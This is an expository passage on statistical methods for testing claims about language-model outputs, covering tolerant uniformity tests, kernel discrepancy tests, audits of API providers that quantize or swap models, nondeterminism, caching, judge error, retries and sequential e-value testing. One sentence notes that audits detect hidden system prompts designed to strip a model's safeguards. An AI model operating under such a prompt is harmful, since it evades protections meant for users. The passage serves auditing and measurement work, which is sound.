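The formula shows how the required number of samples, N, grows, but it doesn't give N itself. Multiplying the number of outcomes by 100 multiplies N by ten, and halving ε quadruples it. The theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues has a constant of 3,200, which for ten numbers and an ε of 0.1 comes to about a million calls. The proof uses that constant, but a test needs far fewer calls. With ten numbers, the departure of size 0.1 that is hardest to detect with chi-square gives five numbers 12% each and the other five 8% each. About 390 calls are enough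 to detect it with 80% power.

### Allowing a small error

No language model is likely to give each number from 1 to 10 with a probability of exactly 0.1. Suppose a model gives five of them 10.2% each and the others 9.8% each, a distance of 0.01 from uniform. Hardly any user would care about this difference, but a chi-square test with about 39,000 calls will still reject uniformity in 80% of runs. With more calls, rejection becomes almost certain, and then it shows only that the sample was large.

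The remedy is to put the tolerance into the claim, as in "the distribution is within 0.05 of uniform". For a small number of outcomes there is a simple and rather cautious refutation rule. On average, chance adds at most ½√(k/N) to the measured distance, and the measured distance exceeds its own average by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) in at most a fraction α of runs. The tester can therefore refute "within ε" if the measured distance is greater than

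ε + ½√(k/N) + √(ln(1/α)/(2N)).

With ten numbers, 1,000 calls and a 5% significance level, the cut-off for "within 0.05" is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.039, or about 0.139. The measured distance will almost always exceed this if the model's true distance is 0.2, but often won't if the true distance is 0.1, which is too close to the claimed 0.05.

This approach needs many samples when the number of outcomes, k, is large. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) proves that, for fixed ε₁ and ε₂, a test that must accept every distribution within ε₁ of uniform and reject every distribution beyond ε₂ needs on the order of k/log k samples. For large k, this is far more than √k.

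When a test allows a tolerance, the number of matching pairs no longer shows whether a model is acceptable. Suppose a model is asked for a number from 1 to 100 and its distribution may be up to 0.15 from uniform. One model returns 42 in 11% of calls and picks evenly among the other numbers in the rest, which puts it 0.10 from uniform, within the tolerance. Another gives half the numbers a probability of 1.5% each and the other half 0.5% each, so it is 0.25 away. In 20 calls, the acceptable model should produce an average of 3.8 matching pairs and the unacceptable one only 2.4. To tell which is closer to uniform, a tester has to learn something about how the probability is spread over individual outcomes, which is why the test needs many more samples.

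### From numbers to strings

Free text has far too many possible outcomes for these tests. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers, and even the square root of that is above 10²⁵. Most of these strings are gibberish with almost no probability, which helps. But a few hundred long answers to an open question may still contain no exact repeats, which leaves no coincidences to count.

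Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, tackle the problem directly. They propose a test of whether an unknown distribution over strings, known only through samples, matches a fully specified one. The specified distribution has to come from a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string token by token and multiplies and adds weights to get the string's probability. The test has four steps:

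1. Choose a length θ such that the specified distribution gives longer strings a total probability below ε/3.
2. Draw the samples, and reject if more than ε/3 of them are longer than θ.
3. Treat all the strings up to length θ as a finite list of k outcomes.
4. Run a tolerant test on that list.

Here ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.

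The cut at θ makes an infinite set of outcomes finite, but the set can still be very large because k grows exponentially with θ. With a two-letter alphabet and a θ of 10, k is 2,047. With Llama 3's vocabulary and a θ of 2, k is over 16 billion. The authors acknowledge that they haven't been able to try the approach on real language models.

The theorem's guarantee is also too strong. The test is supposed to accept whenever the difference is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε, but no finite sample can ensure this when the difference is very close to ε. The tolerant test in the last step only separates ε/3 from ε, so it could accept or reject a distribution in between.

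### Comparing texts by similarity

A practical test for free text has to give up some of the differences between distributions. One way is to compare only a few parsed outcomes. Another is to measure how similar texts are to each other, as maximum mean discrepancy does. Given two samples of texts and a similarity score for any two texts, called a kernel, the squared discrepancy is

average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

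If both samples come from the same distribution, two texts from different samples are on average as similar as two from the same sample, so the result is close to zero.

The kernel determines what the test can detect. If the kernel is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy is the sum of the squared differences in probability, as Arabi and colleagues point out. A test with this kernel would detect any difference given enough samples, but it is useless if no text occurs twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. This works with far fewer samples but misses some differences. For example, if one model writes "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another writes "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability, the two models never give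 the same answer. But at each position both write each word half the time, so this discrepancy is exactly zero.

Rauba and colleagues compare texts by meaning. They form one distribution from the similarities between texts within one sample and another from those between texts in different samples, then measure how far apart the two distributions are.

The p-value usually comes from a permutation test. The tester pools the texts, shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes the statistic, about 1,000 times. If the two sources are the same, the original grouping is just another random grouping, so the p-value is the share of groupings with a discrepancy at least as large as the original. Rauba and colleagues stress that the tester must shuffle the texts rather than the similarity scores, because scores that involve the same text are correlated. The test is unreliable if the texts within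 a sample depend on each other, for example because several came from one response. The samples can also be too small for the test to reject anything. With three texts from each source, the six texts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can never be below 10%.

### Is this API serving the stated model?

So far, people have mainly used these tests to check companies that run open models for others. Such a provider can save money by storing the model's weights with less precision (quantization) or by substituting a smaller model, and the customer sees only the answers.

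Gao and colleagues state the claim as "this API has the same output distribution as the published weights". In their main task, the API and the weights each continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in several languages, with ten samples of at most 50 tokens per passage. In simulations with known changes, the test based on matching positions had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. When it compared outputs by character, which is necessary for models with different vocabularies, it detected every substitution of an unrelated model, but only about 75% of swaps between close relatives such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

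In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine providers. They used a full-precision and a half-precision version as references, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. This keeps the chance of a false rejection below the chosen level of 1%, but reduces the test's power. Eleven endpoints failed. Chance can't explain this, since 31 tests at the 1% level should produce about 0.3 false rejections. No audit cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

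A discrepancy also measures how large the difference is, which a p-value doesn't. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The size of the discrepancy was only moderately related to performance on programming problems, partly because two models can fail the same problems in different ways.

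*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether an API serves the same model as a local copy. The test sends each prompt once and takes the prompts from real conversations, because a dishonest provider could notice an odd prompt being repeated and route those calls to the genuine model. For each of 100 prompts, it collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy. It scores every answer by how high its tokens rank among the local model's predictions, then records where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test checks this by adding up the squared gaps between the sorted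 positions and evenly spaced ones.

To measure power, they simulated a provider that answered some share of the calls with a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. These are the averages for quantized substitutes. In the first row, for example, the substitute was Google's Gemma 2 with each weight stored in 4 bits.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Maximum mean discrepancy | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
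|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% | 47% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% | 33% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% | 1% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% | 1% |

With a significance level of 5%, a test that detects nothing should still average about 5%. The tests therefore had almost no ability to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used the same scores as the rank-based test but pooled them over all the prompts. It was probably weak because differences between prompts hid the difference between models. The rank-based test was better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards, with averages of 86% to 90%. It requires a local copy of the model, so it can't check an API for a model whose weights are secret.

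### Honest providers differ too

Zhu and colleagues also compared each model with itself on a different type of graphics processor. At a 5% significance level, maximum mean discrepancy flagged the unchanged Llama and Mistral models in 14% of trials, and the rank-based test flagged Llama in 9%. One likely reason is that changing the hardware slightly changed the distribution. Computers round as they add, so a total can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, even though it always chose its top token.

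The problem is the same as with the exactly uniform distribution, but total variation distance is a poor way to state the tolerance here because nobody can measure it for long texts. Karvonen and colleagues instead define the claim by a pool of acceptable set-ups, run all of them, and flag an API only if its score lies outside the range of the pool's scores. *API-TAIL* (2026) similarly adjusts for small shifts that act like a change of temperature, then counts the answers that are still very unusual for the model. All 26 honest endpoints in its trial met the false-alarm criterion, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10% of calls.

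A wider pool makes some real differences harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two types of processor for one Qwen model, they had more trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Their method is otherwise much more sensitive than a comparison of distributions because it removes most of the randomness. If the provider discloses its random seed, the tester can repeat the draw, and over 98% of tokens should match. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from genuine ones almost perfectly. Without the seed, a tester can still use the method at temperature zero, but learns little about whether the provider samples correctly at other temperatures.

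A rejection doesn't identify what caused the difference in outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states its claim as "the model's parameters haven't changed", yet it lists software versions, processors and misrouted requests as things that can alter the outputs of an unchanged model. *KBF* (2026), which presents another method for auditing APIs, is more careful and says that a rejection indicates "inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions". For example, when Zhu and colleagues tested one provider's Mistral model, maximum mean discrepancy rejected it in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. The provider was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, maximum mean discrepancy rejected the model in only 21% of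 trials.

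## Collecting samples that match the claim

The refutation rules so far assume that the answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that this is the distribution the claim describes. Draws are independent if one answer has no effect on the next, and the distribution is fixed if its probabilities stay the same from the first call to the last. If any of these assumptions fails, the chance of rejecting a true claim may be well above or below the protocol's significance level.

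### Copies and conversations

Programs that call language models often cache responses to save money. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical cache, such as the one in the popular LangChain framework, keeps one response per prompt and returns it whenever that prompt is repeated. A tester who sends the prompt about the number 7 through such a cache 20 times gets one draw and 19 copies of it, so either all 20 responses are sevens or none are. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the rule "15 or fewer sevens" then rejects the claim in 10% of runs instead of 4.3%. If the true rate is 70%, it rejects the claim in 30% of runs instead of 76%.

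Dai and colleagues keep the cache but make the programmer mark each use of the model as repeatable or independent. Repeatable requests start again from the top of a stored list of draws, while independent requests continue down the list and call the model when the list runs out. A tester can then rerun an analysis without calling the model again or counting any draw twice.

Earlier answers can also influence later ones when the prompt includes them. Nicholson (2026) fed each answer from gpt-4o-mini back into the next request in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the average word overlap between answers from 0.52 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. Twenty answers from one conversation are therefore a poor test of a claim about separate calls.

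### The same request twice

The rounding differences found between honest providers also occur within a single server, which processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes how the software splits up long sums. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this the main reason identical requests get different answers even with all intended randomness switched off (quoted in Willison, 2025).

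Claims about temperature 0 are the most exposed to batching, although many people expect no variation there. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A rounding difference can swap the two probabilities. At temperature 0, the answer then changes from always "eggs" to always "butter". At temperature 1, each probability changes by only a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly any run could detect. Joshi and colleagues distinguish getting identical text every time from having a stable output distribution, and a distribution claim requires only the second.

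Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often a language model gives the same output for the same request. They had the model rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, then resent 100 of the requests, byte-for-byte identical, at least 24 hours later. The model reproduced 78 of the 100 rankings exactly, fewer than the 99 they had required. Most of the differences were small. The top candidate was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates were in the same order.

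To test whether something had changed overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests ten more times, five times on each of two days. Two rounds from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two rounds from different days agreed on 80.0%. They then divided the ten rounds into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways. In 98% of these divisions, the gap between same-group and cross-group agreement was at least as large as the real gap between days. Models from four providers had typical same-day agreement between 74% and 88%, and none was noticeably less consistent across days.

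These results should worry someone who needs identical text, but they are much less of a problem for a claim about the distribution. Draws from a fixed distribution also differ from each other, as much within a day as between days. If the distribution changed from day to day, outputs from different days would agree less than outputs from the same day.

### Changes between hours and days

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, found this pattern in one model. He asked seven commercial models whether medical device documents met a given requirement, and reached each model by two routes, such as OpenAI's own interface and Microsoft's Azure. He sent each of the 14 combinations of model and route the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Ten combinations gave different labels for at least one prompt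 within a single day, for instance "Satisfied" on one run and "Not satisfied" on another.

Within each day, Google's gemini-3.8-flash gave each prompt the same label all five times, but the label changed between days on one prompt by one route and on two by the other. If the probabilities were fixed, five of one label followed by five of another would occur at most 0.2% of the time for a given prompt, and that often only if the two labels were about equally likely. Prompts that evenly balanced would nearly always have produced mixed labels within a day, and none did. The distribution had probably changed between the two days, and a one-day test would have missed it.

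The evidence for regular daily rhythms is weaker. Tschisgale and Wulff (*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, 2026) sent a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months and obtained 6,930 scored answers. They averaged each set of ten and attributed 20.3% of the variance in these averages to daily and weekly cycles.

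The paper's own figures imply that any such effect is small. Scores for single answers ran from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The six reported cycles have a combined power of 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. Chance alone therefore accounts for nearly all the variation. The analysis also tested 88 frequencies with a 5% threshold for each, so about four should have passed by chance, and the six largest peaks in pure noise would add up to a sizeable share of the variance. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that the hour of the call explained less than 0.11% of the variation in whether models answered a question correctly, and the day of the week less than 0.04%.

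Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread their calls evenly over at least a week. This suits a claim about a model's average behaviour over a week. A tester who picks the time of each call at random gets independent draws from the week's average distribution, even if the rate varies, so the binomial rule still works.

OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint to help users notice unannounced changes behind a model's name, but Zhu and Zhang found such codes unreliable for this. Two of the four providers they studied never returned one. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in a single day, and rankings with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than rankings with different ones (85% against 88%). DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant while about 12% of the rankings changed.

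The interface used to reach the model also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its full output on 31 of Suzuki's 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface, but on only 2 through Amazon's. The record for a claim should therefore name both the model and the interface.

### Many samples from few prompts

Suppose a tester checks the claim that a model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests on average by drawing 20 requests at random from a large collection and sending each one 50 times. These 1,000 answers contain much less information about the average refusal rate than one answer to each of 1,000 different requests would, because answers to the same request tend to agree.

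The within-prompt correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if all prompts have the same refusal rate and 1 if the model always does the same thing on a given prompt. With m samples from each prompt and N samples in total, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 64. At an average refusal rate of 80%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the refusal rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is not extreme. The same 1,000 calls give a more precise estimate when the tester spreads them over more prompts.

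| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

More calls to the same 20 prompts would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. A tester who ignores the correlation and applies the 5% binomial rule for 1,000 draws will reject a true claim of exactly 80% in roughly a third of runs. One remedy is to compute a refusal rate for each prompt and treat these 20 rates as the data. Zhu and Zhang likewise warn against treating their 52,988 request attempts as a sample size, because one analysis was based on 31 groups of problems and another on ten rounds of calls.

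The correction applies only when the claim extends beyond the prompts in the run. If the claim is about one fixed prompt, such as the request for a number from 1 to 10, 50 independent calls count as 50. If it is about the average over exactly these 20 prompts, the 1,000 calls give the same precision as about 1,430 draws with a randomly chosen prompt each time (1,000 / (1 − 0.3)). Every prompt gets the same number of calls, so differences between prompts add no chance error.

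### Errors in the parser or judge

Parser errors can cause a test to reject a true "at most" claim about a rare outcome, just as they can with a true "never" claim. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 0.1% of calls, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of harmless answers. The judge will then flag about 1.1% of calls. A test of the claim "at most 0.5%" at the 5% level rejects the claim if the judge flags 10 or more of 1,000 calls, which will happen in about two-thirds of runs even though the claim is true. With 5,000 calls, the test will reject the claim almost every time.

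*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship. If θ is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, then

observed rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ), and so θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (1.1% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. When the outcome is common, the measured rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With this judge, a model that was always wrong would score 30%, and one that was always right would score 90%.

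To measure s and f, people label a random sample of responses by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. For rare outcomes, this sample has to be large. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 300 harmless responses, its false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. With an observed rate of 1.1%, the true rate could then be between zero and about 0.9%, so the corrected figure is too imprecise to test the claim "at most 0.5%". It is better to have someone read every flagged response, about 11 in 1,000 calls, and count only the confirmed ones, which removes the false positives.

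Reading the flagged responses can't reveal the cases the judge missed. *Catching One in Five*, a study of customer-service-style agents that handle transactions, describes an extreme example of this.

In one batch in the 2026 paper, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula cannot correct for these misses, because it turns an observed rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less. The hand-labelled sample therefore has to include responses that the judge did not flag.

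Weak judges also magnify chance errors, since the formula divides by s − f. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the divisor is 0.6, so an error of 3 points in the observed rate becomes 5 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, correcting both with the same s and f can make the worse model look better. Camuffo and colleagues similarly warn that even 95% accuracy in labelling text doesn't protect a study if the errors are related to what it compares.

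### Retrying invalid answers

Many programs repeat a call when the parser can't read the answer, which changes the distribution under test. Suppose a model answers 7 in 72% of calls, gives another number in 8% and gives an unreadable answer in 20%. If the program repeats each unreadable call until it gets a number, the expected share of 7s rises from 72% to 90%.

| Rule for invalid answers | 7 | Another number | Invalid |
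|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Retry once | 86.4% | 9.6% | 4% |
| Retry until valid | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The claim that the model answers 7 in at least 90% of calls is false. With 20 calls and no retries, the usual rule refutes it in 70% of runs. If the program retries until it gets a number, the rule refutes it in only 4.3% of runs, because each run then tests whether at least 90% of valid answers are 7, which is true. If the program retries only once, the samples come from a mixture that matches neither claim. If it also adds a reminder such as "reply with only a number", the retry also tests a different prompt.

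A retry is harmless only if the reason for it has nothing to do with the answer. Suzuki resent 78 calls that had failed because his account ran out of credit. But he kept 39 answers that hit the length limit without producing readable output, and counted them as different from the others. Nicholson excluded refusals along with technical errors, so her results describe only the answers that remained. Even an error message can depend on the answer, as when a provider's filter blocks a response after the model has written it.

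### What a rejection refutes

Suppose a run of 20 calls gives 13 sevens. This would happen, or something more extreme would, in about 0.24% of runs if all of the following were true:

- the model answers 7 at least 90% of the time;
- the calls were independent;
- the distribution stayed the same throughout;
- the provider applied the requested settings;
- the parser read the answers correctly.

Everything on this list except the claim itself is an auxiliary assumption. The result counts against the whole list, and logic alone doesn't show which item is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951. Quine added that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. For example, someone can always keep the claim about the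 number 7 by deciding that the server caused the result.

Such excuses are sometimes correct. When Suzuki requested a temperature of 0, eight of his 14 combinations rejected the setting and ran at their defaults, and the four from Google ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Zhu and Zhang found a provider that ignored a limit on response length and exceeded it 39-fold. A wrong auxiliary assumption can also make a false claim pass its test, as when a cache returns 20 copies of a single 7 that matched the claim by chance.

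An excuse for an unwelcome result usually has consequences that a tester can check without relying on the claim. If the parser misread the answers, a person who reads the 20 responses should find more than 13 sevens. If she finds 13, the parser did not cause the low count. The tester should list such checks in the record before the run and state there that the run gives no verdict on the claim if a check fails. Otherwise the tester may look for faults only when the result is unwelcome.

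The checks need realistic thresholds too. Zhu and Zhang planned to study how well a model can predict from partial reasoning whether a solution will be correct, but they didn't run that study because their checks failed. One check required the model to rank four solutions in nearly the same order each time, with a typical correlation of at least 0.90, but the measured value was 0.40. The two closest solutions in a group typically had scores only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, while repeating a measurement moved a score by about 0.007. More sampling couldn't fix this, and a simulated design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 trials. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown that their thresholds could not be met.

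### Finding the fault

The tester can check the parser and analysis by replacing the model with a random number generator. The tester programs it to return 7 with 90% probability, phrased in the various ways the model phrases it, and sends its answers through the same parser and refutation rule. In 1,000 simulated runs of 20 calls each, about 43 should end in a refutation. If 150 do, the fault is in the parser or the analysis. With the generator set to 70%, about 760 runs should end in a refutation.

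This check doesn't cover the code that sends the requests. To test his, Suzuki sent his 70 prompts to an open model on his own server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. He collected 700 outputs over two days, and those for the same prompt were always identical, so his code was not creating the differences he saw in the commercial models. When he then sent prompts from eight programs at once, the outputs stayed identical with this software but varied on 58 of the 70 prompts without it. Such software doesn't always remove the differences, however. With it, 1.3% of rankings on Zhu and Zhang's server still differed between rounds when the server was quiet, and 10.8% when it was busy.

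Testing a judge requires examples with known labels. A tester can label real responses by hand, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts, or plant errors. Zhu and Zhang made 3,060 comparisons between a correct solution and one with a planted arithmetic mistake. The model ranked the correct solution higher in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the mistake, but the type of mistake mattered more. For large off-by-one errors, it ranked the correct solution higher in only 12 of 36 cases. A set of planted examples should therefore cover every kind of error the judge is likely to encounter.

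The tester can check whether the distribution changed during the run by comparing blocks of calls made at different times. Suppose five blocks of 100 calls give 91, 90, 92, 71 and 91 sevens. The total of 435 in 500 is low enough to refute "at least 90%". But if the rate had been constant, blocks this uneven would occur in only about 1 run in 100,000. It is more likely that something changed during the fourth block. The run therefore ends without a verdict, and the tester shouldn't delete the fourth block and conclude that the claim survived. A new run can begin once the tester has looked for the cause.

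Comparisons between two models need interleaved calls. Suppose a change at the provider lowers the rate at which both models answer 7 from 90% on Monday to 80% on Tuesday. A tester who calls one model 200 times on Monday and the other 200 times on Tuesday will find a significant difference in about 80% of such tests, although the models do not differ. Alternating between the models, with a random choice of which goes first in each pair, exposes both to the same conditions. When the claim is about a single model, the tester can use a second prompt with a well-known answer rate for comparison. If both rates drop together, a change at the provider is a more likely cause than anything specific to the claim.

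## Checking results before the run is over

A model's answers arrive one at a time, so a tester can track the results during the run. Suppose the tester has planned 20 calls to test the claim that the model answers 7 at least 90% of the time, and two of the first three answers are other numbers. The exact p-value is already 2.8%. Stopping now would save 17 calls, but the guarantee behind the refutation rule would no longer hold, because it assumes a single test after the last planned call.

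### Repeated looks

Suppose the tester computes the p-value after every call and stops the first time it is 5% or less, with a limit of 20 calls. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the tester will reject the claim in 9.1% of runs, compared with 4.3% for a single test after call 20. The early bad luck described above happens in 2.8% of runs, and the tester counts all of these as refutations, even though about three-quarters of them would have reached 16 or more sevens by call 20.

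The error rate keeps rising with the number of looks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives these figures for two-sided tests at the 5% level on normally distributed data, with equally spaced looks.

| Looks | Chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The increase is smaller for counts, because an exact test's true error rate at each look is usually below 5%. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated a fair coin tested after every flip and found false rejections in about 17% of runs by 50 flips and 23% by 100.

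If there is no limit on how many times the results are checked, the test is certain to reject a true claim eventually, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes in a discussion of online experiments. As the run gets longer, the observed share tends to stay closer to the true rate, but the deviation needed for rejection also shrinks. Chance fluctuations therefore never become negligible relative to that threshold, and eventually one exceeds it.

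Someone who wants to limit false rejections can't do so just by switching to Bayesian analysis. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) shows that unadjusted early stopping inflates the false rejection rate in Bayesian trials as it does in frequentist ones. A prior that favours "no effect" slows the inflation but reduces power, and the error rate still tends to 100% in a trial that never ends.

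### Planned looks

One solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that McPherson told doctors in 1974 that ten looks would raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at the 1.07% level each time would bring it back to 5%. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* describes this approach, called the Pocock correction, and others that save most of the allowed error for the end. With three looks, the O'Brien–Fleming correction uses levels of roughly 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%, so the last test is almost as powerful as a test without earlier looks. Alpha spending lets the tester change the number and timing of the looks during the run, as long as the results so far don't influence the decision to look.

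These levels assume normally distributed data, but for a small run, a tester can plan looks using exact probabilities. Rejecting the claim at 40 or fewer sevens in 50 calls produces a false rejection in at most 2.5% of runs, so the tester can add an earlier look. Also rejecting it at 14 or fewer sevens in the first 20 calls adds at most 1.1%, for a total of no more than 3.6%. If the true rate of sevens is 70%, the run stops at 20 calls 58% of the time and uses about 32 calls on average instead of 50.

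### Betting against the claim

Another solution lets the tester check the results after every call without deciding in advance when to stop. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets it against the claim, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. After each outcome, the tester bets all the money they now have, and rejects the claim once the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 units at the 5% level.

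For example, someone testing the claim that a coin is fair might bet as though it landed heads 80% of the time. In the scheme set out by Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, each outcome multiplies the wealth by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability under the claim. A head multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is

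½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1,

so the tester should expect neither gain nor loss. Six straight heads bring the wealth to 16.8 and seven bring it to 26.8, which refutes the claim. If there is one tail among the early flips, it takes nine heads.

The wealth after any planned number of flips is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20 under a true claim, because a higher probability would by itself push the expected value above 1.

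Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, extends this to the whole run. If the claim is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine a tester who stops on reaching 20 units, or after N flips if that never happens. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average, so the average final wealth is still 1 unit. Because wealth can't be negative, an average of 1 means that at most 5% of these games can end with 20 units or more. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for a game with no limit. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every flip and stop for any reason.

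The true error rate is usually somewhat lower than α, because the wealth tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing on it. With the 80% bet and a fair coin, the wealth reaches 20 units in 3% to 4% of games. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with no real effect and checked the results 100 times during each run. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a test based on e-values.

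The method also works for the claim about the number 7. A tester who suspects a rate of 70% multiplies the wealth by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after each 7 and by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after any other answer. These odds are fair if the true rate is exactly 90% and unfavourable to the tester if it is higher, so the guarantee covers every rate the claim allows. If none of the first three answers is 7, the wealth reaches 27, which is enough to refute the claim.

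After 14 sevens in 20 calls, the wealth is about 22, which is also the likelihood ratio a Bayesian would use. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show that a likelihood ratio against a single distribution always satisfies the conditions of Ville's inequality. The statistician Abraham Wald based a sequential test on this ratio during the Second World War, and the United States kept the test secret for a time because it saved so many observations.

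### What a badly chosen bet costs

Ville's inequality limits false rejections however poor the bet is, but the speed of the test depends on the bet. Because the wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and the average change in the logarithm per flip is the bet's growth rate. For a model that says heads 85% of the time, the 80% bet has a growth rate of

0.85 × ln 1.6 + 0.15 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.262.

Clerico and colleagues approximate the time to rejection as ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate. Here that is 3.00/0.262, or between 11 and 12 flips. The exact average is nearly 13, again because the wealth usually jumps past 20.

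Here is the same approximation for three bets and two models.

| Bet on heads | Head multiplies by | Tail multiplies by | Flips if the true rate is 60% | Flips if the true rate is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 149 | 25 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | may never reject | 11 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | may never reject | may never reject |

The cautious bet wins slowly against a strongly biased model. The aggressive bets can fail altogether, because the tester's wealth tends to shrink when the growth rate is below zero, even though the claim is false. A formula from Clerico and colleagues implies that if the true rate is 60%, the 80% bet reaches 20 units in fewer than a third of runs, however long they last. The 99% bet loses 98% of the tester's money on every tail, so the wealth tends to shrink even if the model says heads 85% of the time. A bet on 100% heads would lose everything on the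 first tail and could never recover.

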